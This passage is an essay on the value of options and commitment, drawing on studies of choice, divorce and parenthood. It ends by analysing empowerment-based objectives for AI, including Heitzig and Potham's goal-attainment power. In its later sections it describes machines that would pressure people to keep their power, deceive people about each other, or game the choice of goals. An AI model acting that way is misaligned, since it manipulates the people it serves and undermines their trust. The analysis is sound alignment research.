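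A more general objection is that these goods only require people not to use their alternatives, which they can do without losing them. A wife who could leave tomorrow and stays may show more devotion than one who has nowhere to go. This objection seems right about legal and physical alternatives. Marriage requires people to stop treating leaving as an open question, and they can do that where divorce is legal. The value of commitment is therefore a reason for people to bind themselves, but a much weaker reason for anyone else to take away their options.

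### Choices that change the person who judges them

Some commitments are hard to evaluate beforehand, however long people think about them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when people can learn what it is like only by having it, or when it changes what they prefer. Becoming a parent can be transformative in both ways. Villiger (2023), in *Rational transformative decision-making*, explains why Paul thinks such experiences are a problem for decision theory. Under that theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, but someone who can't know how good or bad being a parent would be has no value to use for that outcome.

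Waiting helps only partly with such a decision. In a year, a couple may learn whether their jobs are secure. But if Paul is right, they won't learn what parenthood would be like for them until they become parents.

The philosophers Reuter and Messerli reply that people often don't need this information. They imagine Mary, who bases 40% of her decision on whether her partner wants a child, 35% on money and 25% on what having a child would be like. Her partner wants one, so having a child scores 1 on that criterion and not having one scores 0. Money is adequate either way and scores 0.5 for both. Without the criterion Mary can't assess, what having a child would be like, having a child scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575, and not having one scores 0.175. Even if parenthood turned out to be the worst possible experience for Mary and childlessness the best, not having a child would gain only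 0.25, for a total of 0.425, which is still below 0.575.

Villiger objects that the method gets this result by limiting how much the experience can count. If parenthood could make Mary miserable enough, her misery would outweigh her partner's wishes and everything else. Reuter and Messerli also asked people how much weight they would give each consideration, and on average they gave the experience itself only 17%. But a later replication suggests that people gave it little weight because they didn't know how to judge it.

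Villiger's own solution is that people who want a child can rationally choose to have one if their strong desires have usually led to good experiences, if others who wanted children report that having them was good, and if the remaining considerations are favourable enough. The testimony is mixed. British and German surveys that followed people over time found that parents' average life satisfaction had fallen by the time the child was two or three and stayed lower. A separate analysis of the German data found a lasting decline in only 7.2% of parents and no long-term effect in 88.4%. In another German survey, about 20% of 1,228 parents said they regretted parenthood. Someone thinking about having a child can learn the odds from these figures, but not which group they would join.

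Parenthood also changes the people who are judging it. A mother who says she would never go back is judging by preferences she may not have had before, much as Bob came to approve of the conspiracy theories that had converted him. Before she had children, she loved travelling alone and might have judged her new life differently, and it isn't obvious which judgement should count. A measure of empowerment leaves out both. It would probably record a loss for parents of small children, who have less time and money, even if they would have been delighted with their new lives both before and after having children.

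### Prints and posters that people could exchange

Psychologists have studied much smaller commitments, where they can randomly assign who can change their mind. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught Harvard students to take and develop black-and-white photographs. Each student printed two pictures that meant something to them and then had to give one away. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, and the others could not. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 25 lived with their choice and reported how they felt about it, while 30 only predicted how they would feel.

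The students who made predictions expected the chance to swap to make no difference. But among those who lived with their choice, students who couldn't swap came to like the print they kept more, relative to the other one, than students who could. Only one student swapped, and the researchers left that student out of the analysis. The gap was about as large eleven days after the choice, when students could no longer swap, though by then it was only marginally significant.

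Students who knew that their choice was final may have chosen more carefully. To rule this out, Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment, in which 60 students ranked nine art posters and chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. They learned only afterwards whether they could exchange the poster during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, students who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it 0.71 places higher on average than before. The ranking barely changed among students who could.

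Gilbert and Ebert then described the poster experiment to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather take part in. About 66% chose the version that allowed exchanges, in which people had ended up less satisfied.

Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people try to change what they don't like, and start to see it more favorably only when they can't. For example, the owner of a tiny sports car learns to enjoy how snug it is, while a buyer who can still return the car keeps noticing that it is cramped. Three later studies by Bullens and colleagues, in *Reversible decisions* (2013), support this account. After a final decision, the good points of the chosen item and the bad points of the rejected one came to mind more easily. After a reversible decision, the opposite tended to happen.

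A review of this research, *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), concludes that reversible decisions "unequivocally" lead to less satisfaction and more regret. The original experiments are too small to justify that word on their own. With 12 or 13 people in each group, the photography experiment could reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation, and small experiments that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it. The stakes were also low, because each student liked both prints. Gilbert and Ebert accept that the chance to reconsider may be well worth having when people know little about their options and could make a dreadful mistake, as they might with a job or a marriage.

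It is also unclear how much of the extra satisfaction people should welcome. The students adjusted their opinions to fit what they could have. That is harmless when the choice is between two good photographs, but the same process could help someone feel content in a marriage they ought to leave.

### What happened when divorce became easier

In a footnote, Gilbert and Ebert mention that Americans' satisfaction with their marriages had fallen every year for 25 years, although divorce should have raised the average by removing the unhappiest couples. They cite a suggestion that acceptance of divorce had made marriage feel reversible. The trend is weak evidence for this because so much else changed in those years. Researchers have better evidence about what happened to people in the worst marriages.

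Under older laws in most American states, people who wanted a divorce needed either their spouse's consent or proof that the spouse was at fault. From about 1970, many states introduced unilateral divorce, which requires neither. Thirty-six states and Washington, DC made the change at different times. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2006) compares places that had changed their laws with places that had not yet done so or had no reform in that period.

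Over the 20 years after a state reformed its divorce law, the suicide rate among women was on average about 8% lower than it would otherwise have been, and about 16% lower in the long run. The decline began after the laws changed and was concentrated among women aged 25 to 65, as one would expect if divorce law was the cause. There was no clear change among men. When Stevenson and Wolfers allowed each state to follow its own underlying trend, the estimate for women became slightly smaller and too imprecise to rule out no effect.

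Domestic violence also fell. Between household surveys in 1976 and 1985, the share of couples in which the husband had been violent towards the wife fell by 1.7 percentage points in states that had reformed their laws and rose by 2.5 points in the others. The gap of about 4 points is large compared with an average rate of 11.7%. The timing of the surveys was not ideal, because 31 states had already changed their laws before the first one. The number of women killed by their partners fell by about 10% after the reforms, but it may have been falling already.

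Divorce alone can't explain so large a change in violence, because the married share of the population fell by only 1% or 2% in the decade after a reform. Stevenson and Wolfers therefore infer that violence also declined in marriages that continued, because victims could now credibly threaten to leave. Suppose a violent marriage is worth 2 to a wife. Leaving under the old law, with no share of the couple's property and no right to remarry, is worth 1, so she stays. If the new law raises the value of leaving to 5, her husband has to treat her well enough that the marriage is worth at least 5 to her, or she will leave.

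An unused option can therefore protect people as well as endanger them. A night cashier who can open the safe is worse off because robbers respond to that ability. Being able to leave her marriage makes a wife better off, even if she stays, because her husband behaves differently when he knows she can go. A machine that maximized people's options would have been right to favor allowing divorce.

These findings are compatible with the value of commitment. A violent marriage provides few of the goods that make giving up alternatives worthwhile, so the victim loses little by being able to leave, and leaving may save her life. The study didn't measure how happy couples in good marriages were, so it can't show whether easier divorce made those marriages slightly less secure. The law can also allow divorce but require a wait. About a third of states require couples to live apart first, for between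 six months and five years, and the results held up however Stevenson and Wolfers treated those states.

### Deciding by the toss of a coin

People who are free to leave may still wait too long to do so. The economist Steven Levitt set up a website where undecided people could let a virtual coin decide for them. Visitors made 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, on questions from whether to grow a beard to whether to end a relationship (Levitt 2020, *Heads or Tails*). He surveyed them two and six months later.

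Comparing people who made a change with people who didn't would be misleading, because the two groups differed in age, income and much else. But chance alone determined who got heads, which for most questions meant making the change. For important decisions, people who got heads were 11.2 percentage points more likely to have made the change six months later, and they were also about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale. If the toss affected happiness only through the changes people made, the effect of a change is

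0.241 / 0.112 ≈ 2.15 points

This estimate applies to people so undecided that a coin toss could sway them. The table gives Levitt's estimates for several decisions, with the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Decision | Effect of the change on happiness after six months | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 2.15 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| Quitting a job | 5.20 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
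| Breaking up | 2.70 | 0.2 to 5.2 |
| Going back to school | 0.01 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Having a child | −0.45 | −3.0 to 2.1 |
| All less important decisions | −0.08 | −0.5 to 0.3 |

The figure for quitting a job can't be taken literally, because someone who rates their happiness at 6 or 7 out of 10 can't gain five points. It is so high and uncertain partly because the coin changed the decision of only about 7% of the people considering quitting. The participants were also unusual, since most came through social media connected with *Freakonomics*, the popular economics book Levitt co-wrote, and all were willing to consult a coin about their lives. Fewer than half completed the six-month survey, and those who had followed the coin and were pleased with the result may have been more likely to reply. Levitt checked some answers with participants' friends and found little reason to expect a strong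 bias in the effects on happiness, though he thinks the surveys probably exaggerate how often people obeyed the coin.

Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. His experiment measures the value of leaving, for people who had been hesitating, rather than the value of being able to leave, because everyone who asked about leaving a job or a partner could already do so. Relief at settling the matter can't be the only source of the gains, since tails settled it too. People who hesitate for months keep both options open, and this evidence suggests that some of them are less happy as a result. The results don't cover people who were content with their job or partner and had no wish to toss a coin.

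### People who want to spend, commit or stop

In the discussion under Cannell's essay, Stephen Zhao objected that people do not always want as much power as possible. Tourists pay to go deep into the ocean in a submarine, where they can do very little and can't leave. Environmental protesters volunteer to be tied to trees. Zhao argued that at some point people want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences, even if doing so reduces their empowerment.

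Cannell answered that the tourists are trading one kind of power for another, because they come home with knowledge and a story to tell their friends. This could be true of many submarine trips, but it makes the theory very hard to test, since almost any expense produces a story. It also gets the tourists' motives wrong if they simply wanted to see the bottom of the sea.

Another reader, JenniferRM, asked what the machine would do if she decided, after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems, that she had lived long enough. Cannell agreed that a machine working only for her empowerment would never want her to give up, and he considered this a point in its favour. He imagined a contented man who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray has caused a small brain tumour. Before the tumour, the man would have wanted someone to prevent this, and even now he would probably accept a cure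 if he believed in it.

The argument is persuasive about sudden crises, which usually pass, but less so about a settled decision at the end of a long life or about an incurable illness. Another reader pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia. JenniferRM also noticed that the machine would resist any choice that left her with less than the maximum, not only death. It would resist her giving away half her money, for example, and she did not want to have to negotiate with it. Cannell replied that such a machine would give people power over the machine itself. But a machine scored on people's power would still lose points whenever they used that power to give something up, so it would have a reason to talk them out of it.

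Much of the disagreement was about how far ahead the machine should look. A passenger on an eight-hour night train can reach almost nothing but the dining car until she arrives. A machine with a horizon of one hour would keep her on the platform, where she can still go anywhere in town. With a horizon of a day, it would let her board, because she will wake up in another city. With a horizon of forty years, it would start to take the fare into account.

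Cannell's formula adds up a person's power in every future year, multiplying each later year by another factor of β. Suppose an expensive dinner leaves someone with 100 less to spend this year and every year after. The total loss of power is

100 + 100β + 100β² + … = 100 / (1 − β)

This comes to 200 when β is 0.5, 1,000 when β is 0.9 and 10,000 when β is 0.99, but the person enjoys the dinner only once. If the machine also counted enjoyment, as Cannell suggests it should, it would accept a dinner worth 500 when β is 0.5 and reject it at the two higher values. Cannell's argument that empowerment serves almost any goal holds only as β approaches 1, where the machine would allow the least spending.

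Zhao pointed out that a fixed cut-off creates odd cases near the deadline, where a machine might block a purchase one day and be indifferent to it the next. Matching the horizon to the person's life expectancy doesn't help. The machine would then try to keep its owner as powerful as possible every year until death, so the owner would die with the savings untouched. Changing the horizon changes what the machine hoards, but the measure assigns no value to using power at any horizon.

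Zhao considered a machine that would normally preserve people's options. When it detected that someone meant to commit to a course of action, it would instead work out the person's goal and help them reach it. He doubted this would work, because the machine would have to distinguish a couple who have decided to marry from a couple who have drunk too much champagne in Las Vegas. Asking them to confirm would catch some mistakes, but both couples might say yes. To decide which couple to help, the machine would need some idea of what a good marriage is and whether each couple was likely to have one.

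## Measuring attainable goals instead of available options

A machine could estimate how likely people are to get what they want without judging whether a marriage is good. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) keeps the aim of giving people power and adds nothing about welfare, but it measures power differently. Its measure, goal-attainment power, counts the goals a person would probably reach if they tried, allowing for mistakes, whereas channel capacity counts the outcomes a person could bring about.

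### How likely people are to get what they want

In this approach, a goal is any condition that a person might want the world to meet, such as being in a particular room. The machine works from a list of possible goals, long enough for every state of the world to satisfy at least one. It doesn't try to infer which goals a person actually has.

The machine also has a model of what the person would do to pursue each goal. The model can include bounded rationality, meaning that the person has limited attention, knowledge and self-control and so sometimes chooses wrongly. It can also include habits, social norms and what the person expects others to do.

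For each goal g, the machine calculates a number C between 0 and 1. If the goal already holds in the current state s, C is 1. Otherwise,

C(s, g) = γ × the expected value of C(s′, g)

where s′ is the state one step later and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. C is therefore the probability that the person would reach the goal, reduced a little for every step it takes. A person's power is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, over all possible goals g

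The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so goals that a person would often miss count for less. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2.

In the hall with eight doors, someone who always reaches the room they want has a C of 1 for every room (ignoring the small discount), so their power is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If they take a wrong door one time in ten, each C is 0.9 and their power drops to log₂ (8 × 0.9²) ≈ 2.7 bits, although their empowerment is still 3 bits.

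The exponent also separates control from luck. Suppose Ann can choose between two certain outcomes, and Ben can choose between two coin tosses, each with two results that the other can't produce. Both have 1 bit of empowerment. Ann's goal-attainment power is log₂ (2 × 1) = 1 bit, but Ben can get any particular result only half the time at best, so his is log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, included a small simulation. A door that only the robot could unlock stood between a simulated person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot was not told which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Like the block-pushing experiment by Du and colleagues, the simulation used a grid with no harmful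 squares.

### Seven axioms and what they leave out

Heitzig and Potham derive most of the formula from axioms, much as Pattanaik and Xu derived the rule of counting options. Their axioms for C don't fully specify it, so they openly choose the simplest version that fits. Seven axioms then determine how to combine the goals.

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | It doesn't matter which goals are easy to reach, only how many are and how easy |
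| Monotonicity | Making any goal easier to reach increases power |
| Independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which gives more power |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal that the person cannot reach changes nothing |
| Reliability | Making a likely goal likelier, and a less likely one less likely by the same amount, increases power |
| Delay | Discounting every goal equally doesn't change how situations compare |
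| Additivity | Power in two unrelated parts of life adds up |

Reliability requires ζ to be greater than 1, and the logarithm comes from additivity. When a person can reach k goals with certainty, the formula gives log₂ k, which equals empowerment and ranks menus the same way as Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. The new measure differs from counting goals only when the person might fail to reach some of them.

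Sen's objection to counting therefore still applies. Neutrality implies that being able to reach a hospital counts for no more than being able to reach a particular park bench. If starving is on the list of goals, monotonicity also implies that making it easier to starve increases a person's power.

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use a sum that gives most weight to those with the least power:

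P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), over all people

With ξ = 1, taking away one person's last bit outweighs any gain to another person who already has a bit. Some rule like this seems necessary. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Claire Yang and colleagues found that an assistant maximising one user's empowerment reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of simulated environments, depending on what the assistant could do.

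The machine would also count people's power at later times. It would usually, but not always, take the action with the highest score. Heitzig and Potham recommend this restraint because they expect the measure to leave out some important aspects of power, which a machine that fully maximised the measure might sacrifice.

### The best length for a menu

A machine that maximised channel capacity would make every menu as long as possible. Goal-attainment power has a peak. Suppose a menu has k items, each of which is someone's possible goal, and a person is e^β times as likely to pick the item they want as any particular other item. A higher β means fewer mistakes. The chance of picking the right item is

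C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

This is the same for all k goals, so

I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ C

A longer menu raises the first term because it contains more goals, and lowers the second because it offers more ways to go wrong. Apart from a constant factor, the first term rises at a rate of 1/k and the second falls at a rate of ζ/(e^β + k − 1). Power peaks where the two rates are equal, which is where e^β + k − 1 = ζk, so the best length is

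k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 3, a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the item they want as any other given item. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 items.

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the one wanted | Goal-attainment power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.9 bits | 1.0 bits |
| 6 | 80% | 1.9 bits | 2.6 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits | 4.2 bits |
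| 100 | 17% | 1.5 bits | 6.6 bits |

On the menu that scores highest under the formula, people fail to get what they want almost half the time. This result extends beyond β = 3. With ζ = 2, the success rate at the best length is close to one-half for anyone who makes few mistakes. Such a menu might suit a music library, where a wrong choice wastes three minutes, but it would be unacceptable for prescription drugs.

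The peak appears only because the formula penalises unreliability on top of the loss from mistakes. If ζ were 1, power would keep rising with k, because each new item would add more for the people who want it than it took from everyone else through extra mistakes. The peak's position depends heavily on numbers that are hard to measure. Changing β from 3 to 2 cuts the best length from 19 items to 6, and changing it to 4 raises it to 54. Since experiments have found no single length at which people start to choose worse, a machine would have to estimate β separately for each kind of choice.

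Unlike a count of options, this measure can increase when a menu is better organised, because Heitzig and Potham allow β to depend on the situation. If sorting the 19 items into categories raised β from 3 to 4, people would find what they wanted 75% of the time, and their power would rise from 2.4 to 3.4 bits.

### Confirming orders and withholding dangerous things

Allowing for mistakes also gives a machine a reason to check orders before acting on them. Suppose a person wants a machine to do either A or B, and gives the wrong order one time in ten. The machine decides in advance how many matching orders in a row to require. If the orders don't match, the person starts again. Each order takes one step, and γ is 0.99.

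| Matching orders required | Chance that the machine ends up doing the right thing | C, after the discount for delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.891 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.964 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.958 |

Requiring two orders is best, so the machine asks for confirmation once and then obeys. If it never obeyed, the person could reach neither goal. In the 2025 version, the machine asked twice because the formula left out part of the delay. With γ = 0.999, which describes a more patient person, the corrected formula also gives two confirmations. A machine that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask at all, because the formula for channel capacity includes no assumptions about mistakes.

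The calculation treats mistakes in separate orders as independent, like pressing the wrong key. But someone who is wrong about what they want will usually give the same wrong answer when asked again.

Heitzig and Potham also expect the machine to withhold dangerous things from people who might use them. They offer this as a hypothesis, but the 2025 version works through an example with a pill that puts people into a permanent coma. Someone awake can reach 100 goals, while someone in a coma can reach only one, staying alive. Having the pill adds a little power, because being in a coma is one more possible goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the machine provides the pill only if the person's probability of taking it at each step is below roughly one in a million.

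For most people, this is the right answer. But the rule weighs more heavily against providing something the more likely a person is to use it, whatever the reason. In the same model, if a dying patient could reach only two goals and would succeed in using the pill about nine times in ten, the machine would still refuse if the chance of the patient taking the pill was above about 0.3% per step. It would refuse nearly everyone who had firmly decided to take the pill, including the patients whom Velleman thinks death would benefit.

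The predictions have different kinds of support.

| Prediction | Support |
|---|---|
| The machine offers menus of limited length | Proved for one person who is equally likely to pick any of the wrong items |
| It asks for confirmation, then obeys | Proved for one person, two possible orders and a machine that considers only present power |
| It binds itself to respond to orders in predictable ways | Proved for one person who makes no mistakes |
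| It lets people pause it but not destroy it | Derived for most settings of a model with one person and two buttons |
| It withholds dangerous things from people likely to use them | Conjectured, with one worked example |
| It follows social norms that help people reach their goals | Conjectured |
| It sometimes gives people false beliefs about each other | Conjectured, with one worked example |

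In the example of false beliefs, two people can each cooperate or not, and each does better by doing the opposite of what the other does. When both know what to expect, one of them is certain to succeed and the other has a one-in-three chance. If the machine convinces each that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate, and each has a three-in-four chance. The deception scores higher on the measure because it makes the weaker person much more powerful. Parfit's objective list includes being deceived among the things that are bad for people, but deception lowers someone's goal-attainment power only if it makes their goals harder to reach.

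### Useless switches and swapped buttons

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove how the new measure relates to the old one. They link the two through goal revelation, which is how many bits an observer would learn, on average, about a person's goal by watching what happens. Their result is a chain of bounds:

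B ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence used ≤ empowerment

B is calculated from goal-attainment power and rises whenever that power rises, as long as the power isn't negative. Influence used is the information that passes from the person's actual actions to the course of events.

If people usually reach their goals, an observer can usually tell what someone wanted by looking at what they got. High attainment therefore guarantees high revelation, as long as the possible goals are equally likely and no course of events satisfies two of them. A person's goal can affect the world only through their actions, so revelation can't exceed the influence they use. That influence can't exceed empowerment, which is the most influence any way of acting could have.

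None of these guarantees holds in reverse. In one counterexample, a person has three steps to reach one of four rooms. A machine can give them access to the rooms or to a board of seven switches that control nothing, but not to both. With the board, they can flip any one switch or wait at each step, which allows 8³ = 512 different histories and gives 9 bits of empowerment. With the rooms, they can enter any of the four at any of the three steps or stay where they are, which allows 13 histories and gives 3.7 bits. A machine that maximised empowerment would provide the switches, and the person would never reach a room.

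Goal-attainment power gets this case right, but only because someone left the switches off the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham recognise that the choice of goals can distort the measure, since some goals come in many more variations than others. One remedy they consider is to treat every possible state of the world as a goal. But with seven switches and three steps, a person can reach 64 arrangements of the board, which would score 6 bits. Access to the rooms would let them reach only five states, including the starting one, and would score 2.3 bits, so the machine would again provide the switches.

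Letting the machine list the goals is no safer. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that a machine rewarded for goal-attainment power can game the choice of goals. A person therefore has to decide which goals to list, which is partly a judgement about what matters to people.

The other counterexample has two buttons, each achieving a different goal nine times in ten. Someone then swaps the wires, but the person keeps pressing the same button for each goal. An observer who knows about the swap learns as much about the person's goal as before, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits. Empowerment doesn't change either, because its formula doesn't include goals. But the person now never gets what they want. With two buttons, anyone would soon notice and adjust. People would find it much harder to adapt to a large system that misread their requests in thousands of different ways.

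Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five possible outcomes. Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state highest in 57.8% of the environments. Revelation and the bound B, which ranks these states just as goal-attainment power does, agreed on the highest state in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time. When revelation and B disagreed, the difference was usually small. The state with the highest B was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation.

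These environments favoured agreement between the measures, because every outcome was a possible goal for someone and nothing was miswired. The simulated people also always chose the best action for their goal, so the results don't show how much human error would make the measures disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself.

### What the new measure does in the four cases

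For long menus, goal-attainment power accounts for people's mistakes but not their regret, and it accounts for the effort of choosing only when that effort delays them. Bad options can still raise the score. When a district adds two wasteful health plans to a menu of three, goal-attainment power rises from 1.3 to 1.8 bits (with β = 3), because the formula treats each plan as something an employee might want. If the only goal counted were having the best-value plan, adding the wasteful plans would lower the score, as it should. But whoever chose that goal would have to know what employees want from insurance.

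The measure has the same weakness when options are harmful. Suppose the listed outcomes are a quiet night, opening the safe for a robber, and refusing to open it. A cashier who visibly can't open the safe will have a quiet night, so he can reach one outcome and has 0 bits. A cashier who knows the combination will face a robber and can then open the safe or refuse, so he can reach two outcomes and has 1 bit. The machine would tell him the combination unless it also predicted that the robbery would reduce his power later, for example through an injury.

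The measure handles accidents more easily. In the earlier example of the hall, a person can reach 56 places through safe rooms, or die by going through one more door. Suppose the person enters the deadly room by mistake one time in a hundred, and otherwise gets what they want. The sum inside the logarithm is 56 × 0.99² + 1 = 55.9 with the door open and 56 with it locked, so the machine locks it. But if the mistake happened one time in 200, the sum with the door open would be 56.4, and the machine would leave it open because death counts as one more goal. Counting later power makes the machine much more cautious, as it does with the coma pill.

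Pain can affect the measure if freedom from pain is on the list of goals, but only as one goal among many. For someone who can otherwise reach 100 goals, losing that one lowers the measure by about 0.01 bits. If every state counts as a goal, being in pain is on the list too, and an anaesthetic makes one goal attainable only by making another unattainable. The machine would still offer a conscious patient the choice, because then both goals are attainable. It would have no such reason to give an anaesthetic to a baby, who can't choose.

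The new measure works better for people whose preferences have adapted to having few options. Being content with one way of life raises neither goal-attainment power nor empowerment, but the new measure can also detect obstacles that empowerment misses. Suppose a reform opens three more ways of life to a woman, but even if she wanted one of them, she would give in to habit and her family's expectations nine times in ten. Her empowerment is 2 bits, but her goal-attainment power is log₂ (1 + 3 × 0.01), or about 0.04 bits, so a machine would have a reason to look for what was holding her back. If she would succeed but has simply never wanted another life, both measures give 2 bits, and neither shows whether she is better off.

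The measure also captures part of the value of commitment. A friend's promise of a lift to hospital raises a patient's power, because she can rely on him. A lasting marriage can be a goal like any other, and people could never reach it if the machine always kept their alternatives open. So the machine would delay a couple who wanted to marry, but not for ever. If it estimated their error rate at 10%, it would ask them once whether they were sure and then help. If it raised that estimate to 30% because of the champagne in Las Vegas, it would ask twice under the same formula.

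## Which welfare and harm-avoidance terms to add

Goal-attainment power gives a machine little reason to spare people pain that leaves their abilities intact, so designers may need to add a welfare term, a harm-avoidance term, or both to its objective. A welfare term would reward how well people's lives go, separately from how much they control. A harm-avoidance term would penalize or limit injury, whatever its effect on people's options. Designers would then have to decide what the machine should do when welfare, safety and control conflict.

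### Four ways to combine welfare and empowerment

Suppose an employer is setting up a pension scheme. Policy A offers employees all 64 funds on the market. Policy B offers a menu of 16, with a sensible default for anyone who doesn't choose. Policy C puts everyone in the same fund, with one alternative for people who object. The policies provide 6, 4 and 1 bits of empowerment. The welfare scores in the table, out of ten, are invented.

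| Policy | Welfare (W) | Empowerment (E) | W + 0.2E | W + E | W + 2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all 64 funds | 5 | 6 | 6.2 | 11 | **17** |
| B: 16 funds and a default | 8 | 4 | 8.8 | **12** | 16 |
| C: one fund and one alternative | 9 | 1 | **9.2** | 10 | 11 |

The last three columns are weighted sums of the form W + cE. C scores highest when c is below 1/3, B when c is between 1/3 and 1.5, and A when c is above 1.5. Setting c to 1 makes every doubling of the menu worth one point of welfare, whether it grows from 1 fund to 2 or from 500 to 1,000. That probably overvalues the later doublings, since people gained little from having 16 mental-health exercises instead of 4. Du and colleagues could tell when their weight on empowerment was too high because the spacecraft hovered instead of landing, but an employer would get no such obvious warning from a pension scheme.

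A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise. If B's welfare were 6.5 instead of 8, B would not be chosen at any value of c, because A or C would always score higher. Yet B would still give employees much more control than C and better lives than A.

A floor under empowerment avoids this problem. If the employer maximises welfare among policies with at least 3 bits of empowerment, it rules out C and picks B, even if B's welfare is only 6.5. A floor also suits the Sufficiency View of choice and removes the incentive to hoard. Once a person's savings are safely above the floor, talking them out of an expensive dinner doesn't improve a machine's score.

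The drawback of a floor is that it rules out a policy that barely misses it, however well that policy does otherwise. A policy with 2.9 bits and a welfare of 10 would lose to one with 3 bits and a welfare of 6. Two floors may also be impossible to meet together, as would happen here if the employer required 5 bits and a welfare of 7.

Under strict priority, the employer maximises one aim and uses the other only to break ties. Putting welfare first selects C, and putting empowerment first selects A. Neither order selects B, although B is nearly as good as C for welfare and much better for control. Strict priority is also a problem for preventing deaths, where it seems more attractive. Almost everything people do carries some risk of death, so a machine that put the smallest reduction in that risk above everything else would stop people from driving to the shops.

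The remaining design builds people's wants into the measure of power. Let p(g) be the probability that an employee wants fund g, and C(g) the chance that they would end up with it if they did. The employer then maximises

Σ p(g) × C(g), over all funds g

which is the chance that employees get what they want. Suppose the short menu has a 90% chance of including the right fund, and C's two funds have a 30% chance. The third column uses the same model of mistakes as the earlier menus, with β = 3.

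| Policy | Chance that the right fund is available | Chance of picking it if it is | Chance of getting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 24% | 24% |
| B | 90% | 57% | 52% |
| C | 30% | 95% | 29% |

B wins because the employer knows roughly what people want. If it considered all 64 funds equally likely to be the right one, the short menu would include the right fund only a quarter of the time. The figures in the last column would then be 24%, 14% and 3%, and A would win, just as a helper who knows nothing should unlock every door.

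Weighting options by how likely people are to want them repeats the problem of adapted preferences. A woman who has learned that better jobs are not for women like her is unlikely to want them, so the machine would do little to open them to her. Weighting options by how reasonable it is to want them would fix this and would also make access to a hospital count for more than access to a park bench, but someone would have to judge which wants are reasonable.

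### Matching terms to the four cases

Separate terms for wasted time, injury, deprivation and broken commitments are useful because each requires knowing only part of what makes a life go well. A machine that could measure welfare completely would not need them, because all four affect welfare and would already be counted.

| Case | Term to add | What the machine must know about people |
|---|---|---|
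| Long menus | A cost for effort and mistakes, plus a good default | How often they choose badly, what it costs them and what suits most of them |
| Dangerous options | A limit on serious harm, with room for informed consent | How likely and how bad the harm is, and whether their consent is informed and free |
| Adapted preferences | A floor of basic capabilities | Which capabilities are basic, how much is enough and whether people can really use them |
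| Goods that require giving options up | Credit for goals completed and commitments kept | What they have committed to and whether they still endorse it |

The first term is the easiest to calculate. In the earlier example, the two wasteful health plans raised a random chooser's average loss by $280 and empowerment by 0.74 bits. A machine that subtracted the loss would add the plans only if its designers valued a bit of empowerment at more than $380.

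For dangerous options, a limit works differently from a penalty. If 999 of a betting app's 1,000 users each gain 3 points of welfare and one loses 1,000 points through bankruptcy, the total is still positive, so a machine that only subtracted the harm would approve the app. A limit of one ruined user in 10,000 would rule it out. But the limit also has to be set relative to the alternatives. Otherwise it would forbid an operation with a 2% risk of death for a patient whose illness is 30% likely to be fatal.

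Informed consent can justify allowing surgery and mountaineering, where the danger comes from using the option. Consent helps less when merely having the option is harmful. Asking Velleman's patients whether they want the option of assisted death already gives them a decision to justify. Individual consent also fails for TikTok, because most students would accept it for themselves even though many would pay to have it removed from the whole campus. A harm limit therefore has to cover offering some options, as well as using them.

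Credit for completed goals gives a machine an incentive to let people spend money, marry and finish things, but the machine could also earn credit by encouraging people to adopt trivial goals. Credit for keeping commitments is even riskier if it continues after someone wants to leave, because the machine would then have an incentive to keep a woman in a violent marriage. This credit should apply only to commitments that people made without the machine's encouragement and still endorse.

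### A floor made of capabilities

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) contains the most developed proposal for a floor. It uses Sen's and Nussbaum's work to define when an AI system benefits someone. The definition starts with Q, the set of lives a person could lead given their resources, their abilities and the society around them. Because Q depends on social conditions, an option may not be open to a woman if her neighbours would punish her for using it.

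Each life b gives the person some level of every basic capability, written r(b), and θ is the minimum acceptable level of each. London and Heidari take Nussbaum's ten central capabilities, such as bodily health, play and control over one's environment, as an example. The lives that meet every minimum form the set

Q* = all lives b in Q with r(b) ≥ θ

Their first rule is that no interaction with an AI system may leave Q* empty. Each minimum applies separately, so extra income can't make up for a lack of bodily safety. People must be able to live above the minimums, but they don't have to. A woman who works very long hours because she loves her job is exercising her freedom, while one who does so because she has no alternative is below a minimum.

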